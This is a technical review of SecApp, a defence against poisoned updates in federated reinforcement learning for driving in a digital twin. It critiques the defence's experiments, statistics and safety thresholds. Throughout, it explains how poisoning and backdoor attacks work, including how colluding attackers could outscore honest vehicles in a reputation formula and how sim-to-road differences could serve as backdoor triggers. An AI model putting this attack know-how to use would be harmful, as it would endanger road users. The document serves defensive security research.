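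Ganesh and colleagues tested the method with ten agents, three of them malicious, on pole balancing and other simulated control tasks. All six aggregation rules reached the maximum score of 500 in CartPole within 1,000 trajectories. In InvertedPendulum, only *minimum diameter averaging* reached the top score under every attack. This rule averages the most tightly packed group of updates of the right size. The attacks were random noise, random actions and reversed gradients, all of which are easier to stop than MinMax or MinSum.

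The stronger guarantee assumes that the environments are identical, that a majority is honest, and that every direction in parameter space has some effect on the policy's behaviour. A large network with redundant parameters can violate the last assumption. For example, if a neuron's output has no influence on the action, its incoming weights can change without affecting behaviour.

A policy with close to the best average reward could still crash. Suppose the best policy never crashes and each crash lowers the return by a fixed amount. To guarantee fewer than one crash in 2,000 runs from the average return alone, an operator would need the gap between the policy's average return and the optimum to be less than 1/2,000 of that amount. Neither theorem provides the constants needed to determine when training has reached that point.

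## What a digital twin adds to detection

SecApp's filter compares the vehicles' updates with each other and with the last aggregate. Neither test uses any data from the digital twin, so the twin can add to security only in other ways. It has four possible uses for a fleet under attack:

| Use of the twin | How it could help | Role in SecApp |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training scenarios | The policy learns to handle rare events | Vehicles train in it |
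| Trajectories the server samples itself | The server gets a gradient that no vehicle can falsify | Reduces noise only |
| A record of what each vehicle did | The server can check an update against the driving behind it | None |
| A place to test policies | The fleet never receives a policy that crashes in tests | Tests the finished policy, not the updates |

These uses call for different kinds of twin. *Digital Twins in Intelligent Transportation and Communication Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) defines six categories, including one for a single vehicle's dynamics, perception, planning and control, and another for how a connected fleet interacts. HighwayDT simulates traffic on a stretch of road, which is enough to train and test a policy. A twin would have to follow individual cars to record how each one drives.

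### The twin's part in SecApp's results

In their SecApp paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the system's resistance to attack partly to the experience that vehicles gain in the twin, but their experiments included no malicious vehicles. The researchers compared training with and without variance reduction, in which the server uses its own trajectories to steady the combined update. The table gives the no-collision rates.

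| | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without variance reduction | 82.62% | 84.40% | 85.08% | 81.41% | 73.45% |
| With variance reduction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.46% |

The server's trajectories almost certainly come from the twin. But the vehicles trained in the twin in both cases, so the table shows the benefit of variance reduction, not of the twin as a whole.

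Some of the improvement may come from more training rather than lower noise. The server takes one step per round without variance reduction and a random number of small steps with it, averaging 512/32 = 16 (the vehicle's batch size divided by the server's). If both versions used the same step size and number of rounds, variance reduction updated the policy about 16 times as often. The server also samples about 16 × 32 = 512 trajectories per round, which doubles the data available to an agent training alone.

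The server's samples cannot correct a poisoned aggregate, μ, at the first small step, and the same is true of every later step. When the policy has moved from θ₀ to θₙ, the direction that the server follows is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[v_n]=\nabla J(\theta_n)+\big[\mu-\nabla J(\theta_0)\big]$$

The bracket is the error in the aggregate, and it enters every small step at full strength.

Zhang and colleagues compared SecApp with eleven other aggregation rules and changed only the aggregation step, so every rule used the same digital twin and the same variance reduction. Each of the other eleven still failed against at least three of the eight main attacks, with no-collision rates below 15%. The twin and variance reduction are therefore not enough to stop poisoning.

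The digital twin's scenarios may help, but the experiments can't show how much, because every version of SecApp includes the twin. The twin could even reduce robustness. Varied scenarios prepare the policy for rare events, but they also make honest updates differ more from one another, which makes poisoned updates harder to detect. An experiment could measure the overall effect by repeating the attacks with more and less varied scenarios and comparing how far the no-collision rate falls.

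### Trajectories the server can trust

The server could also use its own trajectories to screen updates. In the first small step of each round, it computes a gradient at θ₀ from 32 trajectories that no vehicle has altered. The variance-reduction formula then subtracts this gradient from itself, so it cancels out. If the server kept the gradient, it would have the trusted reference that FLTrust needs.

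A trusted reference may not be enough, however. FLTrust, one of the rival defences in Zhang and colleagues' tests, had a no-collision rate below 14% under five of the eight attacks. Noise in the reference may be one reason, and a server with a digital twin can reduce that noise by simulating more trajectories.

A server that can simulate enough driving may not need the vehicles. In SecApp's experiments, ten vehicles record 5,120 trajectories per round, all in copies of the twin. A server with enough computing power could record these itself and would have no outside updates to screen. Using vehicles is worth the risk of poisoning if they supply computing power that the operator lacks, or experience from real roads that the twin doesn't contain. But the more that experience differs from what the twin simulates, the less useful the twin is for checking it.

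If the vehicles supply only computing power, the server can check their work exactly. It can give each vehicle a random seed, a number that fixes every chance event in the simulation, so that the vehicle's trajectories and update depend only on the seed and the current policy. The server can then repeat one vehicle's work and compare the two updates. Repeating the work takes 512 trajectories, about as many as the server already samples for variance reduction.

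If a vehicle cheats in every round and the server checks one of the ten vehicles at random each round, the server has a 90% chance of catching that vehicle within 22 rounds. This works even when most of the fleet is malicious. Small rounding differences between computers could grow over 1,500 time steps, so vehicles might also have to log each step. SecApp doesn't include this check, which would not work for trajectories from a real road because nobody can rerun the traffic.

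### Measuring what vehicles do

On real roads, the server would need an independent record of each vehicle's driving. DTB-FL, a system that *Resilient Federated Learning for Vehicular Networks* (2025) introduces, collects part of one. For vehicle i at time t, its twin stores the state vector

$$s_{i,t}=[\,\mathrm{pos}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{vel}_{i,t},\ h_{i,t},\ f_{i,t},\ \rho_{i,t}\,]$$

The entries are the vehicle's position, velocity, radio-link quality, computing speed and reputation, which ranges from 0 to 1.

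A malicious vehicle could lie about its position, velocity, radio link and computing speed to get into the training, so the system measures these itself. At least three roadside units compare the arrival times of the vehicle's radio signal to find its position, and successive positions give its velocity. The units measure the radio link at their own receivers. The server measures computing speed by giving the vehicle a standard calculation and timing its answer. The digital twin then predicts each vehicle's connection and computing speed for the coming round. The server multiplies a weighted average of these predictions by the vehicle's reputation and picks the ten vehicles with the highest results.

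Reputation depends on the updates. If S is the set of selected vehicles, then

$$\rho_{i,t+1}=\beta\rho_{i,t}+(1-\beta)Q_{i,t},\qquad Q_{i,t}=\frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(g_i,g_j)$$

Q is the average cosine similarity between the vehicle's update and the others, and β is 0.5. The server rejects updates with Q below 0.3. It weights the rest by the vehicle's reputation multiplied by its dataset size, and the roadside units don't measure that size. The twin therefore helps determine which vehicles take part, but the server still evaluates an update by its similarity to the others.

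By this formula, a vehicle that starts at 0.5 and scores 0.1 falls to a reputation of 0.3, below the 0.4 needed to take part. The paper's full algorithm instead subtracts 0.1 for a rejected update but never lets the reputation fall below 0.4, so a vehicle would never lose its place. Malicious vehicles in the experiments had an average reputation of 0.15, so the software must have used a rule closer to the formula.

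The experiments simulated 200 vehicles that learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attackers gave their own images random wrong labels. With 30% of vehicles malicious, plain averaging reached 42% accuracy, twin-based selection alone 45%, reputation alone 68% and the full system 82%. According to the paper, the gain from 68% to 82% comes partly from the twin, which picks vehicles with stable connections and so makes honest updates more consistent.

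That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the twin's effect. The version with reputation alone chose vehicles at random, while the full system chose them using both reputation and the twin's predictions. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from selecting fewer attackers, which wouldn't require a twin. Testing a version that selected vehicles by reputation, without the twin's predictions, would show how much of the gain depends on the twin.

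Attackers who work together can get higher scores from the reputation formula than honest vehicles do. Suppose six honest vehicles send updates with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair, and four attackers all send the same vector at right angles to the honest updates. Each attacker scores (3 × 1 + 6 × 0)/9 = 0.33, and each honest vehicle scores (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0)/9 = 0.28. The server accepts all four attackers and rejects all six honest vehicles.

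The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests using the twin to address it. The server would flag vehicles that travel together and send similar updates that differ from everyone else's. This could expose one computer posing as 20 vehicles, because the roadside units would locate all 20 in the same place. The check would miss cars spread across a city that are infected with the same malware, and it might flag honest cars in a traffic jam because they share unusual conditions. The experiments did not test this check.

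A physical record could be more useful for a driving policy than for a photograph classifier. Roadside sensors could in principle measure all eight numbers in the car-following state, as well as the acceleration the vehicle chose. The server could then estimate the vehicle's update for itself, although tracking the vehicle this closely would reduce privacy.

DTB-FL's measurements may not be accurate enough for this. If each position has a typical error of half a metre, three positions taken a second apart give the acceleration with a typical error of about 1.2 m/s². Measurements this accurate would reveal a vehicle that invented an emergency stop but would miss subtler changes. Even half a metre is optimistic, because the paper proposes to synchronise the units' clocks by GPS or the network time protocol. Clocks synchronised by the network time protocol are often off by a tenth of a millisecond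 or more, and a radio signal travels 30 km in that time.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Some systems use a twin to repair models. *Detecting and mitigating adversarial machine learning attacks in autonomous vehicles* (Safaei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each vehicle trains a model to detect intrusions and suspicious behaviour, and federated learning combines these models into a shared one. A scoring system flags vehicles that behave suspiciously. If the twin finds that an attacker has manipulated a flagged vehicle's model, it replaces that model with the shared one. The twin also uses generative AI to simulate attacks that the vehicles have not yet encountered.

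In simulation, the system's F1 score was 99% for known attacks and over 87% for new ones. F1 combines the share of attacks that the system detects with the share of its alarms that are genuine. If the two shares were equal, a score of 87% would mean that the system missed 13% of new attacks and that 13% of its alarms were false. The scores don't measure how safely a car drives after its model is replaced with the shared one. The replacement helps only if the shared model is clean, and an attacker who still controls the car's software could poison the new model too.

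*Digital Twin-Driven Communication-Efficient Federated Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT* (2026) uses a digital twin to correct the shared model. After combining the participants' models, the server measures the combined model's error on simulated data from the twin and adjusts the model to reduce that error. This correction is meant to help the model work in a wider range of conditions, not to stop attackers.

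A server could similarly update a driving policy after each aggregation by taking a few steps based only on the server's own trajectories. Unlike SecApp's small steps, these would not repeat the error in the aggregate. They could undo some of the damage, but an attacker might do more damage in each round than they repair. The paper also warns that its correction can amplify differences between participants' models and make training unstable.

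DTB-FL and both repair systems use supervised learning. DTB-FL's paper lists reinforcement learning for driving as future work. *Hierarchical Federated Transfer Learning in Digital Twin-Based Vehicular Networks* (2026) also trains models to make predictions rather than to drive. Its method groups vehicles by type and uses a data-quality score to protect the shared model from malicious vehicles.

### Running each update in the twin

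The most direct way to screen updates with a twin would be to apply each vehicle's update to a separate copy of the policy, run every copy through the same scenarios and reject updates that cause more crashes. No published system appears to do this for a driving policy. *SecureFed* (2025) does something similar in supervised learning. It builds a temporary model from each participant's update and uses the model's error on synthetic data to help identify malicious participants. The closest example in reinforcement learning is Ma and colleagues' partly successful remedy, which weights policies by their test scores but does not use a twin or a driving task.

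This test would need many runs because a single update changes the policy very little. The no-collision rate can rise by at most 100 percentage points over SecApp's 2,000 rounds of training, so the average net change per round is at most 0.05 points. At that rate, the server would need about 16,000 runs for eight scenarios to end differently. Testing ten vehicles would take 160,000 runs per round, about 31 times as many as the fleet records for training. The test would easily catch an update large enough to ruin the policy at once, but a simple limit on the update's length would catch it too.

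Reward is easier to measure than crashes, but it adds little to what the server could learn from a reference gradient. For a small step η, the change in a policy's average return is approximately

$$J(\theta+\eta g_i)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,g_i\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$$

The right-hand side depends on how well the update agrees with the true gradient. FLTrust estimates this agreement by comparing every vehicle's update with a single reference, so the server doesn't have to run a separate set of trials for each update.

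Testing the shared policy every 50 rounds would take much less computation. The average change over 50 rounds could be as large as 2.5 points, so about 320 runs could be enough to see eight changed outcomes. If the policy got worse, the server could restore the previous version. This test would not identify the vehicle responsible, but it could reveal more if combined with the ensemble defence of Fang and colleagues, in which each group of vehicles trains its own policy. The server could test each group's policy and exclude any that crashed too often. This combination would not need most groups to be honest, but nobody seems to have tried it.

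Testing policies before release would be enough to stop the attacks in SecApp's main comparison from putting a ruined policy on the road. Whenever a rival rule failed in that comparison, the no-collision rate was below 15%. A policy with that rate has less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of completing ten independent scenarios without a collision. The fleet would keep its old policy, and the attack would waste training time rather than cause collisions. A filter is still valuable because it allows training to succeed despite the attack.

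### What a test in the twin would miss

A test before release can miss a backdoor whose trigger is rare. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 simulated runs, a test of 50,000 runs has a 61% chance of missing it. If the trigger is something the twin doesn't model, such as a roadside object, no number of runs will reveal it.

SecApp's backdoor experiments do not include an attack that ordinary tests in the twin would miss. Zhang and colleagues adapted three attacks, BACKDOORL, BadRL and MARNet, in which malicious agents train on false states and rewards so that the policy misbehaves when it encounters a trigger. With SecApp, the attacks succeeded about 3% of the time and the no-collision rate stayed at 100%. With other aggregation rules, the no-collision rate fell below 30% whenever an attack succeeded more than half the time. Either the backdoors also damaged ordinary driving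 or the test scenarios contained the triggers, and in both cases an ordinary test in the twin would have exposed the attack.

Other backdoors are harder to find. Georgia Tech (2026) describes VillainNet, an attack on self-driving systems whose networks contain many smaller networks. The researchers estimate that checking such a system for the backdoor would take 66 times more computing power and time than usual, which they consider infeasible.

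An attacker could also use differences between the twin and the road as the trigger. The following car in HighwayDT brakes at around 6 m/s², with normally distributed variation. Real drivers vary in other ways, and a policy could learn to drive safely when the other car brakes as simulated and dangerously otherwise. In SecApp's threat model, attackers have access to the twin's scenarios, so they could study these differences. To find such a backdoor, the operator would need to test the policy on real roads or on recordings that the attacker has not seen.

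Differences between a twin and real roads also put some honest vehicles at a disadvantage. A vehicle that has learned to avoid debris may send an update that brings no benefit in a twin without debris. If the new behaviour makes the car slightly more cautious, the update may even score worse, and the server might reject it.

### Attacks on the twin

Any defence that relies on the twin gives attackers a reason to corrupt it, and the easiest way may be to feed it false reports. *In-Vehicle Digital Twin-Based Collision Warning Framework with Sybil Attack Detection* (Hasan, Enan and colleagues, 2026) combines a twin inside the car with detection of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as several vehicles. If the twin accepted messages from these fake vehicles, it would contain traffic that doesn't exist. DTB-FL avoids relying on vehicles' reports by measuring from the roadside, but it assumes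 that the roadside units and the server can be trusted.

A twin can also learn from poisoned updates. In 2024, two years before the SecApp paper, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks*, studied a twin that predicts demand on a mobile phone network. Each base station has a local twin that learns from its own traffic, and a server combines these local models into a global twin. The attack is FTI, which the SecApp experiments also use. Each fake participant submits the model

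$$\theta_i=\eta\hat\theta-(\eta-1)\theta=\theta+\eta(\hat\theta-\theta)$$

where θ is the current global twin and θ̂ is the attacker's target. The attack starts with η = 10 and raises it as long as the fake model moves further from the global one. Since a larger η always increases that distance, the search simply climbs towards 20.

On mobile internet data from Milan, the twin's average error was 0.281 without an attack. The fake participants raised it to 100 under plain averaging and under each of the seven existing defences tested. The paper's own defence, which discards extreme values of each parameter and gives more weight to values near the mean, reduced the error only to 72.5. A server that judged updates with such a twin would be relying on a model that the attackers had already corrupted.

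HighwayDT is less exposed to this attack because it is based on drone recordings and standard driving models, not on vehicles' updates. Its live data and scenarios are more obvious targets. SecApp's threat model allows attackers to manipulate the environments that the twin generates, but the experiments barely test this. Ten of the thirteen attacks only craft updates. The other three, all backdoor attacks, come closest to manipulating the environments, but they corrupt only the malicious agents' own training, which gives attackers no more power than crafting updates does. None of the attacks alters an honest vehicle's scenarios, the server's own trajectories or the final tests.

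Altering the scenarios that all vehicles share would be far more damaging. Suppose an attacker changes the twin so that leading cars never brake harder than 4 m/s². If a leader and its follower both start braking from 30 m/s at the same moment, the leader stops in 112.5 metres, and the follower, braking at 6 m/s², stops in 75. Vehicles in the twin could therefore follow very closely without crashing. On a real road, a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 56 metres, so the follower needs a gap of at least 19 metres.

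Every honest vehicle would learn the same mistake, so their updates would agree. SecApp's majority and history tests would give no reason to reject them, and the policy would pass its final test in the same twin. The operator could guard against this by also testing the policy on road recordings kept separate from the twin.

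## What the driving experiments show

In simulated highway tests by Zhang and colleagues, SecApp prevented every crash under all thirteen attacks tested, while each of the eleven rival rules failed against at least three. The tests covered only a narrow braking task in one simulator, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm.

### The test

HighwayDT runs two existing simulators together. SUMO moves the traffic, and CARLA simulates individual vehicles in detail. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the Intelligent Driver Model to make the simulated drivers resemble those in the drone recordings from Baltimore. The model is a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing.

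Each scenario has five cars in a line. The first and last cars brake to a stop, and the policy controls the acceleration of the three in between, using the eight-number state described earlier. Ten agents, two of them malicious, trained the policy over 2,000 rounds. The researchers then ran the trained policy in more than 50,000 scenarios, excluding those in which a crash was unavoidable.

Ten of the thirteen attacks are meant to make the policy worse in general, and the other three plant backdoors. The table gives the no-collision rates for six of the ten general attacks and eight of the twelve rules. The last column shows how many of the ten attacks left the rate at 100%. LIE is the "a little is enough" attack.

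| Rule | Random | FTI | MinMax | MinSum | Adaptive | LIE | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecApp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| DeepSight | 100% | 14.22% | 14.34% | 100% | 12.33% | 100% | 7 |
| FLAME | 100% | 100% | 11.95% | 100% | 8.92% | 29.24% | 6 |
| FedPG-BR | 100% | 10.14% | 13.76% | 14.19% | 8.97% | 100% | 5 |
| FLTrust | 100% | 12.89% | 10.24% | 8.35% | 13.94% | 100% | 5 |
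| Trimmed mean | 100% | 8.36% | 100% | 100% | 7.11% | 23.17% | 4 |
| FABA | 14.54% | 9.51% | 9.87% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Plain average | 14.25% | 12.47% | 12.73% | 10.29% | 14.49% | 11.48% | 0 |

DeepSight inspects the submitted models for signs of poisoning and caps the length of updates. FLAME groups similar updates, discards suspicious ones and adds noise to the rest. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average until the number discarded equals the number of attackers, which must be set in advance.

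The 14.54% rate that Zhang and colleagues report for FABA under the Random attack is hard to explain. The two malicious updates each have a magnitude of about 36,600, far larger than any honest update's, so FABA should discard them and average the eight honest ones. Zhang and colleagues cite the figure as an example of SecApp's advantage, but their version of FABA may contain a mistake or work differently from their description.

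The other rules might also do better with different settings. The paper lists the settings for SecApp but not for the other rules, and SecApp withstood the eight main attacks at only one of the combinations tried. The right value of FedPG-BR's noise estimate σ also varies widely between tasks.

FedPG-BR's results also conflict with earlier work. Minghong Fang and colleagues found that it withstood an attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr when 30% of agents were malicious. In the driving paper, which Fang also co-authored, it failed against three attacks credited to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr when only 20% were malicious. Driving may be a harder task than balancing a pole, but a poor choice of σ could also explain the failure.

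### Why the scores are so extreme

The eleven rival methods have 88 scores for the eight main attacks. Of these, 38 are 100% and the other 50 are between 1.69% and 14.97%.

Long training probably explains most of this. If the combined update points in a useful direction on average, even weakly, the policy keeps improving over 2,000 rounds until it avoids every crash in the test. An attack that reverses the average direction makes the policy keep getting worse, and the flat ends of the network's sigmoid output would then make it hard to recover. Scores in the 80s appear elsewhere in the paper, for agents that trained without variance reduction and may not have finished learning.

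The scenarios also resemble one another, so a policy that brakes properly for one stopping vehicle ahead will probably do so for most others, and a policy that accelerates will hit most of them. The roughly 10% of scenarios in which a ruined policy avoids a crash may be those with gentle braking or large gaps.

The difference between 8% and 14% means little, since both policies are useless. A score of 100% also doesn't show how close the attack came to succeeding, because a rule that barely keeps the average update pointing the right way could score as well as one that removes every malicious update.

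### How often the filter makes mistakes

The filter's error rates measure the screening more directly. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest updates that the server rejects, and the *false negative rate* is the share of malicious updates that it accepts.

| Attack | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | – |
| Random | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| History | 0.7% | 0.3% |
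| Trim | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| FTI | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| MPAF | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| MinMax | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| MinSum | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Without an attack, the server rejects one honest update in 40, or about one every four rounds in a group of ten vehicles. This loss is small if the rejections are random, but it would matter more if they fell mainly on vehicles that had just encountered a rare hazard. The published rates don't show which is the case.

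The Adaptive attack has the lowest error rates of all the attacks, although Zhang and colleagues call it the worst case. Of the 4,000 updates that two attackers sent over 2,000 rounds, the server accepted about four in the Adaptive attack and about 80 in the Random attack, which sends noise. The Adaptive attackers therefore made little use of their knowledge of the rule, so SecApp's success against them is little evidence of how it would perform against a capable adversary.

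The Random attack's 2.0% acceptance rate is also inconsistent with the published algorithm. If the server accepts one of these updates along with eight honest ones, the average moves about 4,000 away from the honest updates. In the next round, the history test accepts any update within ten times that distance, or about 40,000, so both attackers' new updates pass. These keep the average far from the honest updates, so the attackers' updates also pass in every later round. The acceptance rate should therefore be close to either zero or 100%. The software may include a safeguard that the paper omits.

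### Backdoors and larger groups of attackers

The three backdoor attacks succeeded between 82% and 90% of the time under plain averaging. SecApp reduced their success rates to 3.45% for BACKDOORL, 3.12% for BadRL and 2.89% for MARNet, with no crashes in the ordinary tests.

SecApp's advantage over the rival defences is much smaller in the driving experiments. Five of them, including the median, FLTrust and FedPG-BR, also prevented every crash and kept the success rates of all three attacks below 10%. Krum held BadRL to 3.11%, marginally better than SecApp did. The paper gives no success rate for an unattacked policy. Such a policy may sometimes take the attacker's chosen action by coincidence, so part of the remaining 3% may not come from the backdoor.

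SecApp also kept its 100% no-collision rate when Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share to 40%. This share is demanding for a group of ten because, when four attackers send distant updates, no update passes the majority test unless those from all six honest vehicles agree. If even one honest update were unusual, none would pass, and the server would have to raise ψ.

The no-collision rate fell sharply when more than 50% of the vehicles were compromised, as expected for a rule that depends on an honest majority. Zhang and colleagues consider such a large share unlikely in practice, but a flaw in software that the whole fleet runs could compromise that many vehicles.

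In the second application, where ten base stations learn which files to store, SecApp served 77–78% of requests from storage under every attack, compared with 40–50% for random choices.

### What a score of 100% means

If 50,000 independent scenarios all end without a crash, the true crash rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a run of 50,000 successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

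$$(1-p)^{50{,}000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx0.006\%$$

This bound is about one crash in 17,000 scenarios. The published tables give the rate as 100.0%, so rounding could hide one or two crashes. Two crashes would raise the bound to about 0.013%. Scenarios from one generator may also be too similar to count as 50,000 independent tests.

The 0.006% bound applies to a particular trained policy and to scenarios drawn in the same way. It does not limit the chance that SecApp will fail the next time someone trains a policy with it. An estimate of that chance has to count each training run as one trial, however many scenarios follow it. If the thirteen attacks represent thirteen training runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is 21%. SecApp also scored 100% in 16 further tests with larger networks, which would lower the bound to about 10%, and tests with other fleet sizes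 would lower it further. This calculation is rough because it treats different attacks as repetitions of one experiment, but it reflects the uncertainty about the defence better than the 0.006% bound does.

Zhang and colleagues do not report any variation between runs. In the storage experiment, DeepSight served 76.92% of requests from storage without an attack and 79.36% under the Random attack. Noise from an attacker is unlikely to have improved the result, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Chance could matter more in the driving experiments, where the scores are extreme.

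The choice of scenarios matters too. Zhang and colleagues give a condition for the middle vehicle to be able to avoid a crash. When the leading and following cars both brake to a complete stop, it becomes

$$\ell\ \ge\ \frac{v_r^2}{2a_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the middle vehicle, v_r and a_r are the following car's initial speed and braking rate, and v_f and a_f are those of the leading car. The right-hand side is how much further the following car travels before stopping, and so how much the gap between the two cars shrinks. Whether the middle vehicle still fits also depends on the initial gap, which the formula leaves out.

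If the leading and following cars both start at 30 m/s and the following car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 75 metres. The middle vehicle is 3 metres long, so the printed formula requires the leader to take at least 72 metres to stop, which limits its braking to 6.25 m/s². If the researchers used this formula to decide which crashes were unavoidable, they would have excluded every scenario in which the leader braked harder from that speed, however large the gaps between vehicles. A good policy matters most in these emergencies. The software may well account for the gaps, but the paper doesn't say how many scenarios the researchers excluded.

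A scenario without a crash can still be dangerous. In a five-car demonstration without an attacker, the vehicles kept gaps of 4.8 to 20 metres, which Zhang and colleagues describe as safe. At 30 m/s, a car covers 20 metres in two thirds of a second. Neither the no-collision rate nor the reward used in training accounts for near misses or harsh braking.

The experiments also don't compare the agents with a conventional controller. According to the paper, agents trained in such simulators outperform today's adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, but its two sources date from 2004 and 2019, so neither could have tested a policy trained in HighwayDT. A simple braking formula might also score 100% on this task, and it would have no shared policy to poison.

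### The 99.95% threshold

According to Zhang and colleagues, a driving policy based on reinforcement learning needs a no-collision rate of at least 99.95% in validation before it is ready for use. They cite two sources for this figure, but neither contains it.

*Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, voluntary guidance that the US road safety regulator NHTSA issued in 2017, says that no single standard exists for measuring how a company handles each element of safety. Mercedes-Benz's web page *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019) introduces an industry white paper of the same name and gives the goal of being safer than the average driver. In the white paper, Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) say that they do not intend it as a minimum or maximum standard.

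The percentage of scenarios completed without a crash would be a poor safety standard, because what it implies about safety depends on how hard the scenarios are and how often drivers meet them. A rate of 99.95% allows one crash in 2,000 scenarios. A car that met one scenario a day would crash about every five and a half years, which is far too often.

Safety researchers often measure risk per hour of driving instead. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for…* gives the probability of a death or serious injury per hour as an example. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* uses German accident statistics for 2014 to 2019 to derive a benchmark of 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on highways, or about one death every seven million hours.

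To compare SecApp's result with this benchmark, an operator would need to know how often the tested scenarios occur and how often the resulting crashes kill someone. If a car met one such scenario an hour and one crash in 100 were fatal, a crash rate of 0.006% would mean 6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about four times the German figure. If the scenario occurred only once in 100 hours, the risk would be about 1/24 of the German figure. The same test result could therefore be unacceptable or very good, and it covers only one type of crash.

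### How closely the simulation matches a road

The policy controls only acceleration, so it cannot steer around an obstacle or change lanes. The state also contains nothing about cars in neighbouring lanes, pedestrians or the condition of the road.

The policy can brake at up to 12 m/s² (about 1.2 g), while an ordinary car on a dry road usually manages only about 8 to 10 m/s². From 30 m/s, a car stops in 37.5 metres at 12 m/s² but needs 50 metres at 9 m/s². A policy that relies on the stronger braking could avoid collisions in HighwayDT but hit the car ahead on a real road.

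The simulated car behind may also stop in less distance than a human-driven car would. In the stopping-distance formula, it brakes immediately at about 6 m/s², but a human driver needs time to react. At 30 m/s, a one-second delay adds 30 metres to the 75-metre stopping distance. A policy that has learned to brake hard in this simulation could therefore cause a rear-end crash on a real road.

Zhang and colleagues support their claim of a "minimal sim-to-reality gap" by comparing samples of following distances in HighwayDT with those from real-world tests. The comparison is relevant to a car-following task, and calibrating the simulation with real recordings is better than inventing its traffic. But following distances in normal traffic don't show whether the simulation models emergency braking accurately. Drone recordings of a motorway are likely to contain few emergency stops, so the data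 are sparsest for the situations being tested.

Other twins model the car's physics in more detail. *Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety* (2025) also combines SUMO with CARLA, and uses NVIDIA's PhysX software to calculate suspension, stability and the forces between tyres and road. This detail would let researchers test whether the policy still works on a wet road or with worn tyres, though it would not guarantee accurate results.

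### Missing attacks and independent checks

The experiments' most important omission is the Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues, which defeated FedPG-BR and could be adapted to SecApp's history test. They also omit poisoned rewards, as in the attack of Ma and colleagues, and attackers who gradually loosen the filter over several rounds.

The comparison leaves out the ensemble defence from the same 2025 paper. FedPG-BR, from 2021, is therefore the only rival designed for federated reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as the only such rule to date. The newest works in their reference list are from 2024, so they may have finished the experiments before the ensemble defence appeared. Even so, their results don't show that SecApp is better than the strongest earlier defence.

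Zhang and colleagues promise to release HighwayDT once their paper is accepted. To find out why FABA fails against random noise and how the server recovers after accepting a huge update, other researchers would also need the code for SecApp and the methods compared with it. With it, they could repeat each training run with different random seeds and add the missing attacks.

### What regulators ask of simulation

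Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe, but they want proof that the simulation can be trusted. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a *credibility assessment* of the simulation tools. The manufacturer must show what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real measurements and whether they suit their purpose. The assessment also covers whether the data and software are sound and whether the people who use them are competent.

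The United Nations body for vehicle rules has developed a similar approach, the New Assessment/Test Methods. It combines simulation with track and road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in use. A simulated result therefore has to agree with other kinds of evidence.

American guidance has been looser. NHTSA's 2017 document says that companies may combine simulation, track testing and road testing, and encourages them to define the conditions in which their system is meant to work, but it has no compliance requirement. NHTSA was still seeking comments on how to define and assess the safety of these systems when it published its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

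SecApp's no-collision rate is evidence about performance in one manoeuvre, and approving a real automated driving system involves much more than a collision test. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself in limited conditions but can ask a person to take over. The framework covers hardware and software faults, limits on the system's performance and gaps in its specification.

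HighwayDT would need a comparison with measured emergency stops to come closer to the European standard. Researchers could drive instrumented cars on a test track, brake from several speeds on wet and dry surfaces, and check whether the twin predicts the stopping distances and the gaps between the cars. They would have to set the acceptable error beforehand. An error of 5 metres might not matter when cars are 60 metres apart, but it is larger than the smallest gap in the five-car demonstration.

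## The conflict between privacy and screening

To screen for poisoned updates, a server has to examine each vehicle's update, which can reveal where and how the vehicle has driven. The usual privacy protections hide individual updates or add noise to them. SecApp's tests, as published, cannot be run on hidden updates, and noise makes poisoned updates harder to detect.

### What an update reveals

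*Gradient inversion* means working backwards from an update to the data behind it. In the simplest case, the update comes from a single state x, and division is enough to recover it. Each neuron in a network's first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. The gradient for the neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a vehicle is 40 metres behind its leader at 30 m/s, and c is 0.5. The weight gradients are 20 and 15, the bias gradient is 0.5, and dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back 40 and 30.

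With more than one state, each gradient entry is a sum over the states, so the division returns a mixture of them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that overcomes this in networks whose first layer uses ReLU neurons, which output zero for many inputs. If only one example in a batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that example exactly. The attacker then subtracts the example's contribution from the whole gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single unknown example, and repeats the process. A server that observed the network without tampering with it recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

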